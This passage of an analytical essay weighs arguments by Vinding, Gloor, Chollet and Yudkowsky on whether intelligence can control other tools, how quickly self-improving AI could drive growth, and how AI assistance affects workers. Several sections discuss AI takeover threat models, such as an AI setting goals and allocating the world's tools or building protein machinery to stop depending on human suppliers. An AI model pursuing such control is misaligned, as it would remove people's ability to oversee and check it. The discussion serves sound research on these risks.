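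The threshold argument doesn't explain how our ancestors reached the threshold. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits, so the advantages of cooperation and culture today don't explain why these traits first evolved in humans and not in chimpanzees. Something else must have raised ability to the threshold. Upright walking, free hands and shared childcare are candidates, and the first two are on Vinding's list of the tools behind human success.

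Crossing the threshold didn't quickly bring power over the planet, either. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and writing came thousands of years after that. Gloor can point out that hunter-gatherers drove large animals extinct long before farming. Still, for most of our species' history, people had brains that could in principle learn calculus but had nothing like calculus to learn. So a threshold of ability can explain why chimpanzees never built cities, but it doesn't explain why people took so long to build them.

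Gloor suggested that AI might have a similar threshold for improving itself. The human case shows that such thresholds are possible, but one example is weak evidence about whether AI has one, or where it would be.

### When a tool weakens an ability

Tools can weaken the abilities of the people who use them. Cooking may have allowed human teeth and guts to shrink, which would help explain why people now do poorly on a diet of raw food alone. People can also lose a skill within their own careers by relying on a tool, and AI may already be causing this in medicine.

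In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors did without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

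A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they didn't assign procedures at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way. The study suggests that the doctors came to depend on the software, which matters when it is unavailable. It doesn't show that they did worse with the software than they had before they got it.

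The effect may be the reverse for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with detection software to doctors who had trained conventionally. It concluded that training with the software improved the quality of the doctors' later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. Both results could be right, since software that points out adenomas may teach a beginner what to look for, while an expert who already knows may start to search less carefully.

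## Whether mutual dependence rules out control by one faculty

People can depend on a tool and still direct it. A doctor who has come to depend on detection software, for example, still decides where to point the camera and which growths to remove. So Vinding could be right that abilities and tools shape each other but wrong to doubt that some set of cognitive abilities will come to control the rest. Whether that doubt is wrong depends partly on what "control" means.

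### Four senses of control

Someone who says that intelligence controls other tools could mean any of four things:

1. Intelligence sets the goals that the other tools serve.
2. Intelligence allocates the other tools, deciding which to use, when and for what.
3. Differences in intelligence make the largest difference to outcomes.
4. Intelligence is the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits what the others can achieve.

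A thermostat and a furnace depend on each other, but the thermostat controls when the furnace runs. The thermostat can't warm the house, and without it the furnace would run all the time or not at all. Each also affects the other, since the thermostat switches the furnace on and the furnace's heat makes the thermostat switch it off again. But only the thermostat allocates heating, and it stores the target temperature, which a resident chose. On a very cold night, a small furnace may run without a break and still leave the house cold. A bigger furnace would then help far more than a better thermostat, because the furnace is the bottleneck, even though the thermostat still controls the switching.

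The brain and the heart depend on each other even more. A brain without blood stops working within seconds, and the heart stops within minutes if the brain no longer keeps the lungs breathing. When someone runs for a bus, the brain sets the goal and makes the heart beat faster. A weak heart may limit how fast the person can run, but it doesn't set the goal.

Mutual dependence is therefore compatible with control in the first two senses, the two that matter most for takeover. An AI system that set the goals and allocated the world's tools would have taken over, even if it needed power stations as much as a brain needs a heart. Vinding's historical evidence is mostly about the third and fourth senses. It shows that many things besides brains made a large difference, and that brains were often not what held people back.

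But a heart has no goals and can't refuse to work, whereas farmers, power companies and governments have their own goals and can refuse. Anyone who depends on them has to pay, persuade or threaten them, and they can ask for a say in the goals in return. So mutual dependence does limit control in the first two senses when the tools belong to people who want something else. Vinding's third claim is much stronger if AI systems will depend on others as a king depends on farmers than if they will depend on them as a brain depends on a heart.

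### The same dispute about genes

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about whether one of several necessary causes can be special. Developmental systems theorists, such as Susan Oyama, hold that an organism develops from its genes, the rest of the cell and the environment together, and deny that genes are a privileged kind of cause. A gene can't make anything without the cell's machinery, just as a plan can't build anything without materials. *Causal selection in context* (2025) points out that critics simplify this "parity thesis" when they take it to mean, as they often do, that there are no real differences between causes. Oyama and her colleagues have also described parity more modestly, as the view that dividing causes into genes and environment is only one way to group them, which helps in some cases and not in others.

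The puzzle goes back to John Stuart Mill. If someone drops a cigarette in a forest and starts a fire, people blame the cigarette and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Mill saw no scientific basis for singling out one cause, but Waters (2007) offered one in *Causes that Make a Difference*. Some causes are "actual difference makers", which means they actually vary among the cases we want to explain, and the outcomes vary with them. To copy DNA into RNA, a cell needs an enzyme as well as the DNA. But the enzyme is the same throughout, while the DNA sequences differ, so the DNA explains why one RNA molecule differs from another.

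Waters relied on a second property, specificity. An ordinary light switch has two positions, while a dimmer has many, each with its own brightness, so the dimmer is the more specific cause. A DNA sequence is highly specific because many different changes to it produce many different changes in the RNA. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) distinguishes specificity from stability, which is whether a causal relationship still holds when background conditions change. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott 2017) uses specificity to examine cases in which a single protein sets off the growth of an entire body part. Biologists say that such a protein "permits" the process rather than instructing it.

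These are real differences between causes, but they don't always favour genes. In experiments by the ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea, small increases in the threat from predators produced correspondingly small changes in the bodies of wood frog tadpoles, so the predators were a specific cause too. People with the disease phenylketonuria can't break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. The severity of their symptoms is more closely related to how much of it they eat than to which mutation they carry, yet biologists call the disease genetic.

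The philosopher Janella Baxter thinks such examples miss the point, because causes can differ in Waters's sense even if genes aren't the only causes that stand out. In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, Northcott (2009) agrees that researchers are sometimes justified in focusing on genes, but denies that Waters's distinction defeats the parity thesis.

### Brains as difference makers

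By Waters's test, whether brains or tools explain an achievement depends on which people we compare. If two mathematicians use the same library, ability and training explain most of the difference in what they prove. An engineer today and a hunter-gatherer 20,000 years ago have similar brains but very different tools and education. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg 2018) separates an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. The engineer and the hunter-gatherer differ mostly in techne.

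Gloor argues in Baumann's conversation that general intelligence must still be the most crucial factor, since something has to explain why some people achieve more than others. This is a good argument about people who share a culture, but it doesn't apply to comparisons between people and lions, who differ in brains, hands, voices and culture. Even within a culture, people differ in more than their brains. Vinding mentions good looks and an attractive voice as traits that help some people get more out of their culture than others.

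Gloor has a better argument from specificity. Electricity makes nearly everything in a factory possible, but has little influence on whether the factory produces bicycles or ventilators. There are many possible plans, each leading to a different product. So planning seems to direct what the factory makes, which is close to the first two senses of control.

Vinding could answer with an argument from the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz, who argue that a cell controls which products it makes mostly by using different combinations of factors, including signals from its surroundings, and not by varying its DNA. They call this "distributed specificity". Similarly, what a factory makes depends on designs, prices, laws, customers and the machines it already has, and hardly anyone chooses more than a small part of this. Planning as a whole may steer the economy, but it is spread over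 millions of people who want different things. An AI system would have to concentrate much of that planning in itself to gain this kind of control.

*Causal selection in context* warns that researchers' aims, and so the causes they emphasise, depend partly on which causes their methods can find. A history of successful genetic explanations, for example, leads to more research on genes. The same could be true of AI. A developer can retrain a model in weeks but can do little about how fast the world builds power stations, so cognitive ability may look like the most important cause.

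### Chollet and Yudkowsky on where intelligence is

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, defended a view close to Vinding's in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that most human intelligence is in civilisation, not in brains, because people think with books, computers, mathematics and the internet. "We are our tools", he wrote. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet concluded that improving an agent's brain alone cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone cannot raise a factory's output.

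Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 1990s that AI could improve itself very quickly, answered François Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He agrees that no mind can solve problems independently of its surroundings, but objects that needing *some* experience, equipment or help doesn't mean needing a lot of it. Chollet had asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight limbs. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI took three days to learn this, the need to learn it would hardly matter.

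Yudkowsky's main example is the board game Go. Human players learn from a huge store of past games and from stronger opponents, and even the most talented person could not reinvent all of this alone and then beat a professional. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned in three days to play far better than any human, starting from scratch and playing only against itself. If a program can do without human knowledge of Go, he sees no strong reason why a more general one couldn't also do without human knowledge of how to reason or do science.

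One reason is that Go has complete and simple rules, so a program can play millions of games inside a computer and find out immediately who won. Nobody can find out that way whether a drug is safe or whether an ally will keep a promise. Yudkowsky rightly says that civilisation also taught itself by a sort of self-play, since people didn't learn from aliens, but this took thousands of years and many failures in the physical world. AlphaGo Zero does refute the general rule that no single system can surpass what civilisation has achieved by working hard at a problem, but it doesn't settle how far that success extends beyond problems that a computer can simulate.

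Yudkowsky also doubts that civilisation makes good use of all its brains. In a game called Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes this partly to how slowly people exchange ideas by talking, a problem that an AI with a fast connection to its own tools wouldn't have. The game is a good example of how little adding more people can help. But Kasparov, like his opponents, had learned chess from a culture that had studied it for centuries.

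The two also disagree about whether general intelligence exists. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of these problems, because it has regularities. To illustrate this, he uses a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a chance of landing heads of

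(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule's estimate of the chance of heads is one half before any tosses and 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rule does no better than guessing if the coin is fair, but its estimate soon reflects any bias. A person is more general still and can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. So some methods are more general than others in the world as it is, and Chollet's theorem doesn't support his argument. This is less of a problem for Vinding, whose many "hacks" could work in a wide range of situations without a single faculty behind them.

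Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had only computers to work with, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding considers a similar case, in which a million times as many agents write software, and expects hardware production and energy to become bottlenecks soon. The two views are closer than they sound, because Yudkowsky's guess implies that other bottlenecks would use up 95% of the extra speed. The remaining speedup would still transform the field. Neither number comes from data, and models of economic growth are a better way to examine the question.

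Chollet calls software one cog in a bigger process. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees are also only one cog in an ecology, and that this didn't stop humans from getting far ahead of them. This is a good answer to anyone who infers an upper limit from dependence alone. It is less useful for predicting what one AI system could do by itself, because humans got ahead as a species, through culture, over a very long time.

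Yudkowsky also expects the dependence to end. He argues that an AI that could design proteins at will could build its own biological machinery, and would then need few of the economy's other products. If so, farmers and power companies could no longer constrain it by refusing to supply it. But the AI would first need someone to make the proteins, and probably many rounds of experiments, so it would still depend on others for a time.

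### Von Neumann and lions in armour

Gloor and Vinding agree that an average brain could not have matched von Neumann's achievements, but Vinding writes that mathematical genius is not obviously the right talent for someone who wants to rule the world. He would sooner study the brain of Putin or Trump. He quotes von Neumann's reported view that if others wanted to bomb the enemy tomorrow, it would be better to do it today. Vinding doesn't think this sounds like a brain optimised for taking over the world.

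The quotation is weak evidence because it shows what von Neumann favoured, not how well he would have done if he had sought power. Vinding's broader point is stronger, which is that winning power depends heavily on persuading people, judging rivals and keeping allies, and a person can be brilliant at mathematics without being good at any of these. But these skills are also largely cognitive, and an AI system that had them would be a problem whether or not they belonged to the same faculty as its mathematical ability.

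Chollet also uses exceptional people as evidence, but reaches the opposite conclusion from Gloor. If the brain were the defining factor, he says, people with the highest IQs would have taken over the world, and they haven't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people who greatly influenced history typically had more than intelligence to help them, and mentions the "rather sad story" of William James Sidis, a child prodigy who ended up in obscurity. But he thinks simulating a large population of average humans at high speed would accelerate science.

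In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that people are too alike for us to learn much from their differences. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten separate genetic parts, and half the population had each part. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal in a species, and von Neumann had the same basic machinery as everyone else. Yudkowsky compares relying on human differences to studying the cleverest chimpanzees to find out whether humans can reach the Moon.

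This is a good reply to Chollet, and Gloor can also use it. If such a small difference in brains separates von Neumann from an average mathematician, a much larger one might matter enormously. But the example comes from mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking. Thinking is a much smaller part of running an army or a chip factory, so the same difference in brains may affect the result less.

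The lion example is about tools that don't need a clever user. Gloor asked Baumann whether there could be a world full of tools made for lions, in which the lions make people's lives miserable. Vinding suggests that lions with powerful armour might have killed large numbers of early humans.

Armour would have made lions more dangerous. It works even if its wearer doesn't understand it, so Vinding is right that a tool can add power without adding intelligence. But the lions couldn't have repaired the armour, improved it or thought of another use for it. Unless they grew it themselves, they would have depended on whoever supplied it. The armour would have greatly affected who killed whom, which is control in the third sense, but the lions still wouldn't have been allocating any tools.

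Vinding also objects to Gloor's question about tools for *inferior* cognitive ability. A mathematical genius with poor social skills and a charming person who can't do sums are each inferior in one respect, and they need different help. Pocket calculators and satellite navigation help experts less than they help people who are bad at arithmetic or at finding their way. So whether better tools favour the most able depends on the tool.

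### When better tools widen the gap

Gloor's most important argument is that tools amplify differences in intelligence. He says these differences matter little in a simple environment without tools, where a lion will eat Einstein but not necessarily a local hunter who knows how to protect himself. Being smarter helps far more in a complex environment, so he expects advancing technology to make a quick AI takeover more likely.

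Whether this follows depends on how ability and tools combine. Suppose two agents with abilities of 1 and 1.2 have the same tools, which improve from level 1 to level 100. The table compares three simple formulas for what each agent can achieve.

| Formula | Results with tools at 1 | Ratio | Results with tools at 100 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability × tools | 1 and 1.2 | 1.2 | 100 and 120 | 1.2 |
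| Tools to the power of ability | 1 and 1 | 1 | 100 and 251 | 2.5 |
| Ability + tools | 2 and 2.2 | 1.1 | 101 and 101.2 | 1.002 |

With the first formula, tools make both agents a hundred times as powerful, so the ratio of their power stays the same. The difference grows from 0.2 to 20, but the ratio usually matters more in a contest between rivals. With the third formula, power comes almost entirely from tools rather than ability. Gloor needs something like the second formula, because he is talking about how far an agent can get by being "more intelligent than the competition".

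His Stone Age example doesn't support the second formula over the first. A superintelligence that runs out of electricity achieves nothing if its ability is multiplied by zero, so the example fits equally well if tools never change the ratio. It counts only against the third formula, in which great ability would be enough even without tools.

The second pattern could plausibly arise, though, if advantages multiply across the steps of a project. If the abler agent does 1.2 times as well at each step, it does about 2.5 times as well over five steps. Better tools will then widen the gap if they let people attempt longer projects, with more steps that need good judgement, but shrink it if they take over the difficult steps.

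Gloor lists other features that he thinks make intelligence more useful, such as regularities to discover, plenty of data, a variety of things to explore, and inventions that carry over from one use to another, as a programming language works on many computers. He also thinks intelligence is more useful when much is left to discover. He admits that in poker, the best players have a smaller edge over average ones than they did five years earlier, despite better software for studying the game, partly because the game is closer to being solved. Gloor thinks gaining influence in the real world is different, because people have not already found most of the good moves.

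Vinding's first reason for doubting a quick takeover is in effect that the world becomes more like poker as technology advances, because everyone gets closer to the limits of what is possible. Physics may be fairly close to such limits in some areas, such as predicting the motion of planets. This is less plausible for biology, or for politics, where opponents keep changing what works. Gloor's position seems stronger on this point, but only for areas where much remains to be discovered and a cleverer agent can use the discoveries before others copy them.

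All three formulas also assume that both agents have the same tools. If the less able agent, with an ability of 1, has tools at level 100 and the other has tools at level 1, the less able agent leads by 100 to 1.2 under the first formula and by 100 to 1 under the second. Baumann made a similar point in 2017. He thought a smarter-than-human AI could easily use what people have written on Wikipedia, but would find it harder to use knowledge that nobody has written down, or tools that require a body.

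### Does AI assistance help the best workers most?

Experiments with AI assistants offer some evidence about which formula describes people at work, because researchers can give the same tool to workers of different ability. In most early experiments, less able workers gained more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained only a little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

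Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had started below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. Gains of that size would take two people with abilities of 1 and 1.2 to 1.43 and 1.40, closing the gap. But on a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. An assistant helps weaker workers only if it is good at the task, or if they can tell when it isn't.

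Otis and colleagues (2024) found that AI advice widened the performance gap among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The advice made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with it, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. For abilities of 1 and 1.2, changes of that size would raise the ratio from 1.2 to 1.5. The struggling owners tended to ask for help with harder problems, which may explain part of the result.

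The difference between the studies fits the idea that a tool's effect depends on which steps it takes over. A support agent can often send a suggested reply unchanged, so the assistant does the part that separates good agents from poor ones. A business owner still has to decide which advice to follow and then carry it out. However, the jobs, countries and measures of success also differed, so other explanations are possible. The assistants were also built on models that are now far out of date, and better ones might take over more of the judgement.

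The gap between AI systems and the people who use them matters more for Gloor's argument. An assistant that brings a weak worker up to the level of a strong one may itself be better than both at the task. The workers can keep up with each other only while they have access to the assistant, which the company that runs it can withdraw.

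## What mutual dependence implies for the speed of growth

AI assistants also help their developers build better assistants. Good expected this kind of loop to end in an intelligence explosion. Vinding expects growth much like today's, because a better AI model is only one of many things that growth depends on. Mutual dependence can lead to either outcome, depending on how strongly those things help one another and whether more of one can make up for a shortage of another.

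### Vinding's two models

In 2022 Vinding described two simple models of how "intelligence" develops, a single-bottleneck model (his Model 1) and a many-bottleneck model (his Model 2). In the single-bottleneck model, human cognitive abilities are by far the main constraint on economic and technological progress. Once machines surpass people in enough of these abilities, they keep improving themselves and the economy doubles within months or weeks. In the many-bottleneck model, cognitive abilities are an important constraint, but so are factories, energy, scientific instruments and much else. Machines overtake people over many decades or even centuries, and growth continues roughly along existing trends.

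Vinding presents the models as opposite ends of a spectrum and finds the many-bottleneck model considerably more plausible. He puts the chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in less than a year at below 20%. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Vinding's main evidence is that growth has slowed while computers have become better than people at more and more tasks. He argues that if human cognition were the main bottleneck, growth should have been rising, because engineers already rely on superhuman software. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s. It doubled about three times after 1960, and Vinding finds no earlier period in which growth was slower after three doublings than before them.

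He also argues that many technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors, pumps and power lines are often about 90% efficient, so better designs could raise their output by only about a ninth. Signals already cross the Earth at nearly the speed of light. The fastest supercomputer had about a tenth of the performance it would have had if the trend from 1993 to 2013 had continued.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel. Intel designs chips with computers, and faster chips let the design software do more of the work. Yet Intel's growth was slowing when Naam wrote in 2010. He concluded that positive feedback doesn't always cause runaway growth, because negative feedback also slows it down. The example shows that self-improvement isn't enough for an explosion. But hundreds of people still worked on each chip,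 and a faster chip couldn't produce more engineers, so we can't tell from Intel what would happen if computers did all the design work.

The fall in world growth may also have other causes. Commenters on Vinding's post pointed out that population growth slowed over the same period. Vinding accepts that this mattered a great deal, but says that innovations per person have declined too. One of his graphs of this decline relies on Isaac Asimov's 1993 history of science, and a commenter objected that such a book is likely to miss recent discoveries whose importance wasn't yet clear.

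Another commenter called Vinding's examples of near-perfect technologies "seriously cherry picked". A heat pump can in theory deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity when it is 10°C colder outside than inside, but actual heat pumps deliver about four. A typical field turns only about 0.1% of the solar energy it receives into food. Vinding replied that he hadn't meant his examples to be representative. His examples show that some past gains can't happen again, but not that few large gains remain.

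### Explosive growth with many bottlenecks

The most important objection came from a commenter who accepted nearly all of the many-bottleneck model. The commenter argued that growth could still explode, even if cognitive abilities are a modest part of what people need to reach their goals and machines overtake people gradually. More output pays for more researchers, whose ideas lead to more output. This loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because an investor can pay for more machines but can't pay for more people and wait 20 years for a return.

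Vinding calls this by far the most plausible way in which growth could explode. He agrees that many bottlenecks don't rule out an explosion, but thinks they make one much less likely, because no single breakthrough would remove them all. Machines have long been replacing people at one task after another without raising the growth rate, and he sees no reason for the remaining tasks to be different. The number of industrial robots was growing by about 12% a year. He argues that if robots eventually did most of the work and each produced no more innovation than before, the economy would grow by no more than 12% a year.

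The commenter thought the current growth of robots was irrelevant, because the use of a new technology can jump suddenly when it overtakes an old one. For example, nobody would use the number of fusion power plants built while fusion is still a research project to forecast how many there will be once it is cheap. Vinding replied that there would be no jump if machines overtook people task by task and businesses adopted them at the same pace.

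This disagreement is partly about what kind of machine overtakes people. A welding robot replaces people only at welding, so automation by machines like it happens in small steps. An AI model that could learn most office jobs would replace people at many tasks at about the same time, but the economy would still need welding, which the model couldn't do.

### A ring of tools

A toy model shows how much difference the number of tasks can make. Suppose there are n tools, each of which helps to build the next, with the last one helping to build the first. Energy might help to produce materials, materials help to produce machines, and machines help to produce energy. Let xᵢ be the amount of tool i. It grows in proportion to the amount of the tool before it:

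dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ₋₁

The number aᵢ is the strength of the link. In the long run all the tools grow at the same rate g, so that gxᵢ = aᵢxᵢ₋₁ for each of them. Multiplying these n equations together cancels all the x's and leaves

g = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)^(1/n)

The growth rate is therefore the geometric mean of the links. If every link is 3% a year, the ring grows at 3% a year. If AI then makes one link 100 times stronger, a ring of two tools grows at 30% a year, because the square root of 100 is 10. A ring of ten grows at 4.8%, because the tenth root of 100 is about 1.6.

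The result changes a great deal if AI strengthens more of the links. The table shows a ring of ten, with rates compounded continuously.

| Links made 100 times stronger | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 23 years |
| 1 | 4.8% | 15 years |
| 2 | 7.5% | 9 years |
| 5 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 7 | 75% | 11 months |
| 10 | 300% | 2.8 months |

If cognition is only one link, Vinding's expectation of fairly ordinary growth is reasonable. But if better cognition makes every link 100 times stronger, because smarter systems also run mines, factories and power stations better, the growth rate rises 100 times too. The economy in this ring would double within a year only if AI made at least seven of the ten links 100 times stronger. Vinding gives such a doubling a probability of less than 20%. The speed of growth therefore depends less on the number of bottlenecks than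 on how many of them better cognition can ease, and by how much.

Early on, some tools can also grow much faster than the long-run rate. Suppose all ten tools start at 1 and one link becomes 100 times stronger. After ten years, the tool at the end of that link has reached 36, the next one 6.3 and the one after that 1.8. Most of the others are at about 1.35, as they would have been without the stronger link.

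Real economies are more connected than a ring, because most tools help to build several others. In this kind of model, extra connections can speed up growth but never slow it, and two tools that strongly improve each other can grow quickly even if the rest don't. If AI software and computer chips each raised the other at 30% a year, both would grow at least that fast, even inside a much larger network that was growing at 3%. However, this assumes that the slow parts of the network never hold back the fast ones.

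### From strict bottlenecks to increasing returns

Slow parts do hold others back if production needs them in fixed proportions. Suppose progress depends on whichever is smaller, the supply of chip designs or the supply of factories. If the two are in balance and AI produces 100 times as many designs, progress doesn't speed up.

At the other extreme, tools may raise one another's productivity. Suppose two tools grow according to

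x′ = xy and y′ = xy

where x′ and y′ are their rates of increase. Each tool's percentage growth now depends on how much there is of the other. If both start at the same level x₀, each grows as x′ = x², which reaches infinity at time 1/x₀. To compare this with the ring, multiply the right-hand sides by 0.03 and start both tools at 1, so that they begin by growing at 3% a year:

| Years from the start | Level of each tool | Growth rate per year |
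| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 16.7 | 2 | 6% |
| 30 | 10 | 30% |
| 33 | 100 | 300% |
| 33.3 | Infinite | Infinite |

The two tools grow explosively together, though neither controls the other and neither could grow without the other. So mutual dependence alone doesn't imply slow growth, contrary to what one might infer from Vinding's argument. Since nothing real becomes infinite, the explosion would end when one of the tools reached a limit. If that tool then stopped growing, the other would return to growing at a constant rate.

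*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for such loops. It multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds up the results, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. If the total is above 1, a 1% higher level of technology makes new improvements arrive more than 1% faster, and growth accelerates even if the number of researchers and computers stays the same. If it is below 1, growth slows down unless those inputs keep increasing. If it is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. The ring is in this last category because every elasticity in it is 1, so strengthening its links makes growth faster but never makes it keep accelerating. In the example that explodes, a 1% rise in both tools makes them increase 2% faster.

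Yudkowsky asks about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more cognitive work a system can do after using its cognitive work to improve itself. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. AI could therefore improve explosively, at least for a time, without explosive growth in the world economy.

Past industries suggest that the returns are usually too low. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing technology has been well below 1, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. This explains why Intel slowed down even though it could use its own chips to design better ones. It also supports Thorstad's argument that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions without enough evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom overcomes the reasons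 for scepticism. But those industries relied on human researchers, whose numbers didn't automatically increase when the technology improved. When AI does the research, better technology also increases the effective number of researchers.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 how much the predicted speed of growth depends on such assumptions. In one of their models, which fits recent decades reasonably well, tasks that are hard to automate hold back the rest, so growth stays moderate. In others, self-improving AI makes output infinite in a finite time. They didn't claim that those models were realistic, and they discussed bottlenecks that AI might be unable to remove.

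Vinding's network of tools also contains loops that help growth. AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips, which they use to train better models, which earn more revenue. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with research in each sector that makes research in other sectors more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation advanced fast enough, but whether it will is one of the points in dispute.

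Automating research may matter less for growth than automating production. According to the economists Trammell and Korinek, growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of making more machines. Machines that did all the research would speed up this change, but might not cause it without automated production. Vinding similarly argues that a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy. But Trammell and Korinek's argument implies that he would be wrong if machines also built the hardware and power stations.

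### Can more thinking replace more computers?

If better software were enough, an AI company could start what researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion without waiting for factories. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

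But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power used for research ("research compute"), and L is the research labour of people and AI. F combines K and L into research effort. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. θ is a constant.

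The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters most. It measures how easily labour can replace compute in F. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and an explosion happens if φ + λ is above 1. Under some earlier estimates, this is possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires φ alone to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

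The next table shows what happens if research labour grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. It gives the two inputs equal weight, which is a simplification.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | None |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 times |

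Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, this suggests that computing can replace employees. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which makes a software-only explosion plausible.

However, AI models also became much larger over those years. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, the relevant price is that of a large experiment, which rose faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending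 on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

The data also include only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used 90%. The two figures may use different definitions of research, and a constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

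Progress in software may also depend on computers because some algorithms help only when a company trains a large model. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is the model's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10, and after that they add nothing. Historically, algorithmic progress seems to have been faster for large models. But this could be because companies expected to have more computers each year and so looked for algorithms suited to larger models. If so, they might find algorithms that help smaller models if the supply of computers stopped growing.

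People could also be the bottleneck, if AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives how much research would then be possible with unlimited computing power:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. People move to the tasks that AI can't do. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the same people could achieve without AI.

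| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 21.5 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |

These ceilings are much higher than the word "bottleneck" suggests. Even when no task can replace another, AI that does 90% of the tasks can make research ten times as productive, because everyone can work on the remaining tenth. The table also answers Vinding's question about why future automation should matter more than past automation did. With σ at 0.25, automating the first half of the tasks multiplies the ceiling by 2.5, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by more than 20. Growth could therefore stay unremarkable through decades of automation and rise sharply near the end. But these figures assume unlimited computing power, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

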